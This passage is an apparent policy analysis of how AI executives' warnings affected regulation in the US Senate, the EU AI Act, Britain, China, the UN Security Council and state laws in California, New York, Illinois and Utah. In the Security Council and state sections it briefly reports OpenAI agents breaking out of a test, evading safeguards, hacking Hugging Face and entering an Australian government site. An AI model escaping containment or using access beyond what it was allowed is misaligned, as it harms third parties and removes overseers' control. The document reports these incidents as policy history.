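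Its origins were mixed, however. Blumenthal called for mandatory testing, independent access and liability in his opening statement in May, before Altman testified, although the two had already met in private. Marcus and Bengio had asked for licences or something close to them. Hawley contributed the right to sue. By July Blumenthal had adopted Hawley's worry that companies would capture the agencies regulating them, as well as his remedy, and told the witnesses that private lawsuits were a good check on regulators. Hawley had doubted in May that an agency would work, but he accepted one in September. A bargain between the two senators explains the result at least as well as a warning from either executive.

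Between September and December, Chuck Schumer, the Democrat who led the Senate, held nine "AI Insight Forums", which were closed to the public and mostly to the press. The guests at the first, on 13 September, included Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Nadella, Bill Gates and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. More than 60 senators came, but they could not question the guests as they would have at a hearing. Hawley refused to attend and called the event a "giant cocktail party" for big technology companies.

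Schumer said afterwards that he had asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that everyone raised a hand. As with the extinction statement, they agreed on a general position without requesting a specific policy.

The forums fit the reassurance reading better than anything else that year. Executives had a privileged place, and one of the nine forums dealt with "doomsday scenarios". The roadmap that Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024 proposed no licensing system and left committees to write the rules. Its most prominent recommendation was to raise federal spending on AI research to at least $32 billion a year. But Schumer had been working on an AI plan since April 2023, before Altman testified, and in June he had called innovation the plan's "north star", so he may have wanted a light approach from the start. The guests also included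 people who strongly distrusted the companies, so attending did not guarantee influence over the result.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies, but one part bound companies directly. Using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make demands of industry for national defence, it required developers of very powerful models to tell the government:

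- when they were training such a model, or planned to
- how they were protecting the training process and the finished model from theft and attack
- how the model had performed in safety tests

The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

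| | Altman's proposal, May | Voluntary commitments, July | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September | Executive order, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence needed | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Safety tests | Models must pass | Companies promise to test | Condition of a licence | Companies must report results |
| Audits or outside testing | Independent audits | Companies promise outside testing | Oversight body may audit | No audit required |
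| Legal force | None | None | None, never enacted | Binding until January 2025 |

The reporting rule was a weak external restriction, because a company that told the government about a dangerous model could still release it. But the rule turned part of July's promise to test models into a legal duty to disclose the results, which is evidence against the idea that the promises had satisfied the White House. In January 2024 the administration said the Commerce Department had begun to collect the reports.

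Parts of the order resemble what the executives had asked for. It used computing power as a measure, which Altman had called the easiest option, and its special threshold for biology fits Amodei's testimony. Anthropic had also briefed federal officials on its biological research, and by Amodei's account all of them found the results disquieting. Yet biosecurity experts outside the companies were raising the same concern, and some thought the order might be too weak. Inglesby, a specialist in health security, suggested to a Senate subcommittee on 8 November that the government quickly assess whether the order as written would address the most serious biological risks or whether Congress needed to act. He also wanted an agency to audit the models.

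The best-known account of what moved Biden himself comes from Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, and doesn't involve a chief executive. Reed said that demonstrations of AI had impressed and alarmed the president, including fake images of himself and his dog and a tool that could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. He said Biden had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and came away more worried. The administration had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so some of the concerns about bias and privacy behind the order predated the executives' warnings. Reed's account is an anecdote told to reporters, and it can't rule out the influence of the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, who had met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House on 4 May.

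### Why no licensing law followed

Congress never voted on a licensing system. That would be expected if the warnings had reassured senators, but Congress also failed to pass technology laws on subjects where no executive had warned of catastrophe. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had spent nearly four years on the harm that social media does to children. Their Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Hawley had complained in July 2023 that there was much talk about big technology companies and "absolutely zero movement" toward bringing serious legislation to the Senate floor. Licensing AI was a newer and more contested idea, and its supporters had not yet agreed on the text of a bill.

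There is therefore some evidence that the executives' warnings spurred senators to favor regulation, but it is modest. It is strongest for Blumenthal, who changed his view on creating an agency between two hearings full of warnings, and for Graham, who cited Altman's position to argue against IBM's. Even for them, the executives' influence is hard to separate from that of Marcus, Bengio and Russell, of ChatGPT, and of regret over social media, which was the reason senators gave most often for regulating AI. The evidence that the warnings reassured senators is weaker. Senators clearly liked and trusted Altman, but none of the members who praised him in May said that his care made a law less necessary.

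The restrictions that did result were easy to reverse. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reporting rule. Altman returned to the Senate that May and argued against requiring companies to get government approval before releasing their models.

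## Europe, Britain, China and the United Nations

The executives took the same warnings to governments outside the United States, whose plans for AI already differed widely.

| | Position in March 2023 | Law binding frontier developers by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Negotiating an AI law proposed in 2021 | Yes |
| Britain | No new AI law planned | None |
| China | Rules on algorithms and synthetic media in force | Yes, mostly about content |
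| UN Security Council | Had never met about AI | None |

Britain is the most useful test of whether the warnings spur regulation, because its government was not already writing a law and would have had to change its mind to pass one. A government that was already writing one would probably have finished it without any warning.

### The AI Act before the warnings

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. Its draft sorted AI systems by use. Software that screened job applicants or marked exams was "high risk" and would have to meet strict requirements, while a chatbot would mostly have to make clear that it was a machine. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Legislators added those rules later. The executives' warnings can't have caused the Act, but they might have shaped these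 additions.

Most of the timing counts against the idea that the warnings influenced the EU's rules. EU governments agreed on a text covering general-purpose AI in December 2022. Two committees of the European Parliament approved duties for "foundation models", the most powerful general-purpose systems, on 11 May 2023, five days before Altman testified to the US Senate and 19 days before the extinction statement.

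The pause letter of March 2023 did come early enough to influence the AI Act. Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act replied with an open letter in April. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, promised rules for powerful AI, and called for a world summit. This is decent evidence that a warning encouraged legislators, but Altman and Hassabis had not signed the pause letter.

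### What OpenAI wanted from Brussels

OpenAI was lobbying on the Act before its chief executive began touring the world to call for regulation. TIME obtained EU records of the company's contacts with officials, which Perrigo described in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told the Commission they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI also wanted legislators to:

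- drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work
- exempt minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions
- let companies update a model quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first

The version of the Act that Parliament passed in June 2023 omitted the amendment, as well as earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so OpenAI may not have been solely responsible. Parliament also added specific requirements for foundation models, including risk assessments, and OpenAI told TIME that it had supported treating these models as a separate category.

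In the paper, OpenAI described its precautions at length, called them "industry-leading" and appeared to suggest that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarised the message as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI was trying to reassure officials that the risk from its products was manageable, as companies in most industries do, and this did not depend on a warning of catastrophe. Its employees had given similar assurances at the June meeting, saying that they knew about the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them. Those assurances did not obviously win officials over, since a Commission source told TIME that they left that meeting thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation", like other large technology companies.

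On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the law, accused him of blackmail. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The episode made his calls for regulation look insincere to critics, but it was not a discrediting effect in the sense used here, because Chander and Leufer distrusted OpenAI and wanted the law to be stricter.

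### Von der Leyen's speech

In her State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023, von der Leyen (2023) read out the whole extinction statement and attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She named no company or executive, so it is impossible to tell whether the developers' signatures impressed her more than the scientists' did.

Kayser-Bril sees the speech as a success for the industry, and is right that von der Leyen soon went on to praise the voluntary rules that seven American companies had accepted. But first she urged Parliament and national governments to adopt the AI Act "as soon as possible". She wanted companies to commit voluntarily to the Act's principles "before it comes into force", as an interim step towards the law. Her proposal for a global panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate science panel, did show some deference to the industry,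 because it included technology companies alongside scientists and independent experts.

In November 2025, her Commission did propose postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses. But that was two years after the speech, and the proposal kept the rules for the most powerful models.

### The final rules for powerful models

The strongest resistance came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models as negotiators were settling the final text. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and that the law regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying technology. Earlier that month, all three had signed an international declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

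The three governments argued mainly that strict rules would hurt European innovation. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Trust in Altman or Amodei is therefore an unlikely explanation for their position, even though, on the reassurance reading, governments that believe such a warning may still leave the companies to regulate themselves.

They won only part of what they wanted. Under the deal negotiators reached in December, the strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

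These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

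The best evidence that warnings changed the Act is its description of systemic risk. In the preamble, legislators listed chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The Commission's 2021 draft had mentioned none of these dangers, and Altman and Amodei described several of them to the US Senate in 2023. However, legislators attributed the list to "international approaches", and by then independent scientists and several governments had raised the same dangers. The warnings probably influenced which risks the law covers, but it is unclear how much of that influence came from the executives.

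### Britain from Downing Street to Bletchley

In a March 2023 white paper, Rishi Sunak's government proposed to leave AI to existing regulators and to pass no new law at first. In April it set aside £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. On 24 May, the day of Altman's remark about leaving Europe, Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street. The government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.

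When the extinction statement came out six days later, Sunak said the government was looking at it very carefully. In June he announced a global summit on AI safety and said the three companies would give British researchers early or priority access to their models. The taskforce shows that his government was interested in powerful AI before the meeting, but the government began emphasising catastrophe in public afterwards.

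In a speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the extinction statement and said that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", so he evidently did not think the experts had the danger under control. But he also said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute to study the most capable models.

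Sunak believed the warning and wanted outsiders to check the companies, but he did not want a law, so neither main reading fits his position well. Executives had often stressed how little anyone knew about where AI was heading, and Sunak took this ignorance as a reason to do research before legislating.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk attended. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration on catastrophic harm. Several governments and companies also agreed that governments should help test new models before release, but the agreement was voluntary. The British institute can study a model before release only if the developer provides it, and cannot block its release.

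The institute has nonetheless become a source of outside expertise. It tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in 2024, and took the name AI Security Institute in 2025. That September, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, Deputy Prime Minister Lammy told the UN Security Council that the institute had more dedicated researchers than any similar body in the world.

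Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It has not introduced such a bill, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 did not list one. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed their plans partly to align with the Trump administration.

Two weeks after the update, the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, cited the executives' warnings as a reason for governments to act. He told the Security Council that the founders of the technology were saying that preventing disaster "cannot just be left to them", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "We cannot ignore them," he said, "because they are right." He added that governments could not "outsource to private companies"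 their duty to protect people.

Miliband was speaking publicly at a meeting that Altman and Amodei had just addressed, so some of this may have been courtesy. His priorities were rigorous testing, transparency and stronger defences against AI incidents. For transparency, he relied on the leading companies' offer to show governments what they were doing, and said that both sides should follow through on it. He agreed with the executives and refused to leave the problem to them, but he still depended on their cooperation.

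### China's rules and its suspicions

China was regulating AI companies before the Western executives' warnings. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and those on synthetic media in January 2023. In April 2023 regulators published draft rules for generative AI, which took effect in a milder form that August. The extinction statement came out a month after the draft, so it can't have prompted it. The rules had other purposes, such as controlling what AI systems tell the public and how developers use data.

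Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI. In July 2023 China's representative told the Security Council that AI should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington on 24 September 2026, he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports.

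Chinese leaders are more suspicious of American proposals for dealing with the danger. The *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, read Amodei's September essay calling for slower development as an attempt to hold China back. The newspaper rejected the proposal because of who made it, which comes close to a discrediting effect. It had grounds for suspicion, since Amodei has long supported limits on exports of advanced chips to China and told the Senate in 2023 that securing the AI supply chain was one of his three priorities. Still, Chinese leaders might have rejected a call for restraint from any American, and a newspaper's reaction doesn't show that Amodei's essay changed their policy.

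At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He also said that businesses, "especially tech giants", should be subject to legal regulation and public oversight. China therefore objected to other countries deciding the limits on AI.

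### The Security Council briefing

Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Britain had called the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, where Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke. The United States chaired another in 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. At a debate in September 2025, speakers were already saying that misuse of AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*.

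The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the Council's presidency, convened it after a summer of AI incidents. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI. On the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics site. These events gave diplomats reason to worry whether or not they believed AI company leaders' warnings.

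Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to AP's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Their requests were fairly detailed. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
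- ways for states to assess the most capable models and verify each other's commitments
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents

Altman also asked for common standards, incident reporting and secure channels for sharing news of threats. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Unlike the licences he had proposed in 2023, the standards and reporting would not by themselves require a company to get permission before releasing a model.

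Yoshua Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said the companies had admitted that their products might carry catastrophic risks but had offered no convincing technical solution, according to El Balad's *مجلس الأمن يعقد جلسة رفيعة المستوى حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*. He called for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Bengio saw the companies' decision to keep racing despite understanding the danger as a reason to restrict them, which is the opposite of what the reassurance reading predicts.

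The fourth speaker, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had the strongest reason to be afraid, since OpenAI's agents had attacked his company. But he warned against "fear-based narratives" and science-fiction imagery, and thought the greater danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. He wanted companies to disclose full records of what their agents had done, and more open-source AI. Hugging Face's business depends on open-source models, so he also had a commercial interest in promoting them.

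The governments disagreed about whether to regulate AI internationally. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to atomic energy and said that the international community must regulate it. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any global regulatory scheme. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." Sunak had made a similar point in 2023 to justify a new public institute, whereas Kratsios used it to argue against new international bodies. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so the briefing had little chance of changing the American position.

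The meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents that week. It resembled the notification system that both executives had requested, but the two governments were already discussing it before the briefing. The summer's hacks are a more obvious cause of the deal than the executives' request.

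### Why institutions came more easily than laws

None of these governments passed a binding limit on frontier developers that clearly began with the executives' warnings. The EU and China have laws that bind developers, but officials started work on them before the warnings. The warnings had their most visible effect in Britain, where they helped bring about a summit and a public institute. But the taskforce that became the institute already existed, and European legislators had asked for a summit before Sunak met the three executives.

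The difference may depend more on how hard it was for officials to respond than on how far they believed the warnings. Sunak could set up an institute with public money and the companies' goodwill. A licensing law would have needed time in Parliament, and might have driven away investment or annoyed Washington. The companies also had reasons to welcome an institute, since it gave them expertise and could not stop them from releasing a model. A warning that only slightly increases officials' concern may be enough to prompt the easier response but not the harder one.

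These cases are not fully independent, either. Because the AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, British ministers could expect OpenAI and Anthropic to face some binding rules even if Britain passed none. That may partly explain Britain's reluctance to legislate, along with doubts about whether a law was needed.

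## State legislators who cite the executives' own warnings

California, New York and Illinois passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers while Congress and the British government put off binding rules for them. The legislators behind the state laws explained their reasons in press releases, opinion articles and letters, many of which quote AI companies or their leaders. If the executives' warnings spurred regulation anywhere, the evidence should be in these states, where legislators both cited the warnings and got bills passed.

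### What the bills required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's final text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it from unauthorised access, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it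 in September.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large frontier developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report certain safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report violations. A floor analysis from the California Legislature lists these duties but no compulsory audit, shutdown capability or ban on risky releases.

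Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models. Gounardes (2025) writes in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that these companies had to publish safety protocols and disclose serious incidents. Bores writes in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that they also could not release a model if their own tests found that it would unreasonably risk catastrophe. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025) put the maximum fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

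Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version that December. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) presents it as stronger than California's law because developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and pay fees that fund a new state office to enforce the rules. It also cites an "increase" in fines for repeat violations to $3 million, which is more than in California but a tenth of what the legislature had voted for. The sponsors' list of the law's duties no longer includes a ban on risky releases.

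In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, the first state law to require outside safety auditors, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, which credits the law to Representative Daniel Didech. California returned to the subject on 9 September 2026 with a law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. State laws were beginning to cover outside auditing, one of the main parts of SB 1047, two years after that bill was vetoed.

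In Utah, the Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. It used the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers that earned at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) lists its main requirements:

- a public safety plan
- a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach
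- reports of safety incidents to a state office within 15 days
- a right for whistleblowers to sue

It cleared a House committee without dissent and died in the state Senate.

### Four uses for an executive's words

Sponsors and legislative staff have used the companies' statements in four main ways: to prove that the danger is real, to show that companies can't restrain themselves, to hold a company to its word, and to answer the charge that a bill is hostile to industry.

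The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis written for a hearing on 2 April 2024, uses the executives' warnings mainly as proof that the danger is real. It reproduces the extinction statement and names Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Sutskever among its signatories. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had complained that the bill forced developers to guard against "imagined threats of machines run amok" with no basis in reality. The staff replied that this claim "stands in direct contrast to the very clear public proclamations from industry leaders" and academics.

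Warnings from one part of the industry made it harder for another part to deny the danger. OpenAI's position had similarly weakened IBM's at the Senate hearing in May 2023. The staff also quoted Hinton and Bengio, who both endorsed the bill itself. They agreed with some of the trade groups' complaints about vague definitions. The four legislative findings at the start of the final bill mention weapons of mass destruction but cite no executive.

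Sponsors have also quoted the companies' test results, which are more specific than a warning about extinction. When the RAISE Act passed the New York Senate on 12 June 2025, Gounardes's press release cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had also said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. In a press release about SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed to "concerning capability jumps" in the companies' own reporting. Other specialists can repeat or dispute a test, but not a chief executive's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

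Bores used the executives' words to argue that companies can't restrain themselves. In his article, written in late 2025 while the RAISE Act awaited Hochul's signature, he said that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had clearly described themselves as in a race. He asked readers to imagine that Company A tests a model for six months, while Company B tests for three and launches first. Company A loses customers, so it cuts testing to three months for its next model, then to two, then to one. Bores added that the laboratories acknowledge their models could enable engineered pandemics or escape human control, but "merely acknowledging these outcomes does not prevent them".

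Bores concluded that competition was making AI company leaders keep building, whereas the reassurance reading is that they would only keep building if they had the danger under control. His argument works even if every chief executive is sincere and competent, so praising Amodei's character would not rebut it.

Sponsors have cited companies' existing commitments at least as often as their warnings. In August 2024, after OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener opposing SB 1047, he replied that the bill "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that when the bill passed, he called it a "commonsense measure" to codify existing commitments. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes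 Bores telling CNBC that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law".

The promises they meant included those seven companies made at the White House in July 2023. The committee staff quoted several of them, along with Altman's written testimony that it was "vital" for companies to meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release. Sponsors in California and New York used the voluntary commitments as a starting point for legislation, whereas the reassurance reading treats such commitments as a substitute for it.

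A sponsor who says that a bill only requires companies to do what they have already promised can't easily demand more. If the commitments are weak, the law will be weak too, although the state can at least punish a company for breaking them. Wiener's own bill went further than he described, because the companies had not promised to hire annual auditors or to accept lawsuits from the attorney general.

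The promises also help sponsors accused of hostility to industry. "AI companies know their own best practices better than regulators do," Bores wrote, but he argued that someone still has to enforce them. He says the RAISE Act protects careful companies from careless rivals, as New York's cybersecurity rules did without driving banks out of the state. Wiener's office said that SB 53 would create a "level playing field". Anthropic's support for SB 53, recorded in a California State Assembly analysis, also strengthened this argument.

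Wiener combined several of these uses when he responded to the veto in September 2024. In a statement from his office, he said the companies "acknowledge that the risks these models present to the public are real". He called their commitments admirable, but said they were unenforceable and that such promises "rarely work out well for the public".

### "Sam Altman is right"

On 31 July 2025, Gounardes and Bores issued a statement responding to a warning from Altman. He had said that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant", and that although he kept trying to "flash the warning lights", the world was not taking the companies seriously. The two sponsors replied, "Sam Altman is right: the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, 2025). They also accused large technology companies and venture capitalists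 of funding a disinformation campaign against their bill.

| Possible use | Relevant words in the statement | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the danger is real | Altman's remarks on biological threats | Good |
| Admission that companies can't restrain themselves | None: the sponsors complain of lobbying, not of a race | Poor |
| Holding a company to its word | None: the remarks they quote contain no promise | Poor |
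| Answer to the charge of hostility | "Altman and other AI leaders are making the case for us" | Good |

The sponsors' agreement with Altman went beyond what he had said. In the remarks they quoted, he described a danger and complained that people were ignoring it, but he didn't call for regulation, let alone the RAISE Act. Two months earlier, he had told the US Senate that he opposed requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. It is fair for the sponsors to cite his warning in support of their own remedy, as long as nobody mistakes that remedy for his.

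Gounardes and Bores had introduced the bill in March, and both houses had passed it in June, so the statement is not good evidence that Altman prompted it. They did write that they took "these safety threats incredibly seriously, which is exactly why we introduced the RAISE Act", but the threats were known well before July, and the sponsors had cited other authorities for them. On 12 May, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (Gounardes, 2025) opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, citing repeated warnings from "scientists, engineers, and international bodies". *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, an opinion article by Bores and Gounardes from the same month, did put AI developers first in its list of those who had warned of the danger, ahead of scientists and international bodies.

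In July, Governor Hochul had yet to decide whether to sign the bill, so Altman's warning could still have influenced her, and she was probably the reader the sponsors had most in mind. She signed it, but only after the maximum fine for repeat violations had fallen from $30 million to $3 million. Even if the warning made her more willing to regulate, it did not stop the bill from getting weaker. In their announcement of the signing, the sponsors blamed technology lobbyists for spending millions to kill the bill or weaken it. As evidence of the danger, they quoted the International AI Safety Report, by a panel of experts from 30 countries, and did not mention Altman.

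### Citing a warning and being moved by one

Most of the other quotations are no better as evidence that the warnings persuaded legislators. Wiener and Bores had already written their bills. They quoted the executives to defend those bills against technology companies, which find it hard to dismiss what another technology company says.

The extinction statement is also linked to SB 1047 more simply, through campaigners who worked on both. In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means proposing it or helping to draft and promote it. One of SB 1047's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation that had collected the executives' signatures nine months before Wiener introduced the bill. The fund might well have sponsored the bill without any executive's signature, but the signatures gave it something useful to show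 legislators.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should govern frontier models. SB 53 adopts key parts of their report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The report gave Newsom a reason to sign SB 53, and it came from experts he had chosen himself. SB 53 was also much less demanding than SB 1047, so he could sign it without changing his mind about how dangerous AI was.

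Better evidence would come from legislators who had no stake in the bills. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported that the RAISE Act passed the New York Senate almost unanimously, and Bores says that a majority of Republicans in the legislature supported it. Republicans in the survey by Jacobson and colleagues gave private companies more weight than Democrats did, so the executives' warnings may have helped to win them over. But Republican legislators may equally have supported the bill because its duties were mild, or because of the bioweapon scenarios that scientists had been describing for years.

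By 2026 Wiener, Bores and Didech could cite events more alarming than the executives' speeches. In a letter on 4 September, they, Gounardes and Senator Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois called on frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", under which independent parties would verify that companies were holding back until safety research caught up. Wiener's office linked the letter to new reports on how OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, and to the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The legislators called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot", the same phrase OpenAI had used nine days earlier to describe the incident.

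Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), legislators who wrote three state safety laws, asked AI companies in a letter to regulate themselves through a pact because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. The request may look like reassurance, and they credit the laboratories with the necessary "technical expertise". But they also say that the companies have a "moral responsibility" to deal with challenges they "have set in motion", and that the pact would not replace action by states, Congress or other countries. They were not following Amodei, because his essay calling for slower development came out eight days after their letter.

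By then, Bores had little trust left in technology companies. He posted that month that they have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. He thought the companies' warnings were accurate and their lobbying was dishonest, and both beliefs led him to want stricter laws, so this was not a discrediting effect.

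### The White House and the Utah bill

State legislators faced federal pressure. In 2025, congressional Republicans proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years, a use of federal law to override state law known as preemption. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving money not meant for building networks under BEAD, a federal programme to expand broadband. The order could not cancel a state law, which takes a court or an act of Congress, but it made such laws more expensive, since a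 state might have to defend them in court and do without the federal money in the meantime.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Illinois and California passed their laws on auditors the following year. The order evidently did not deter these states, all of which had Democratic governors and legislatures, though it may have encouraged them to accept weaker laws.

Republicans control Utah's legislature. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the majority leader of the state Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill then failed in the Senate.

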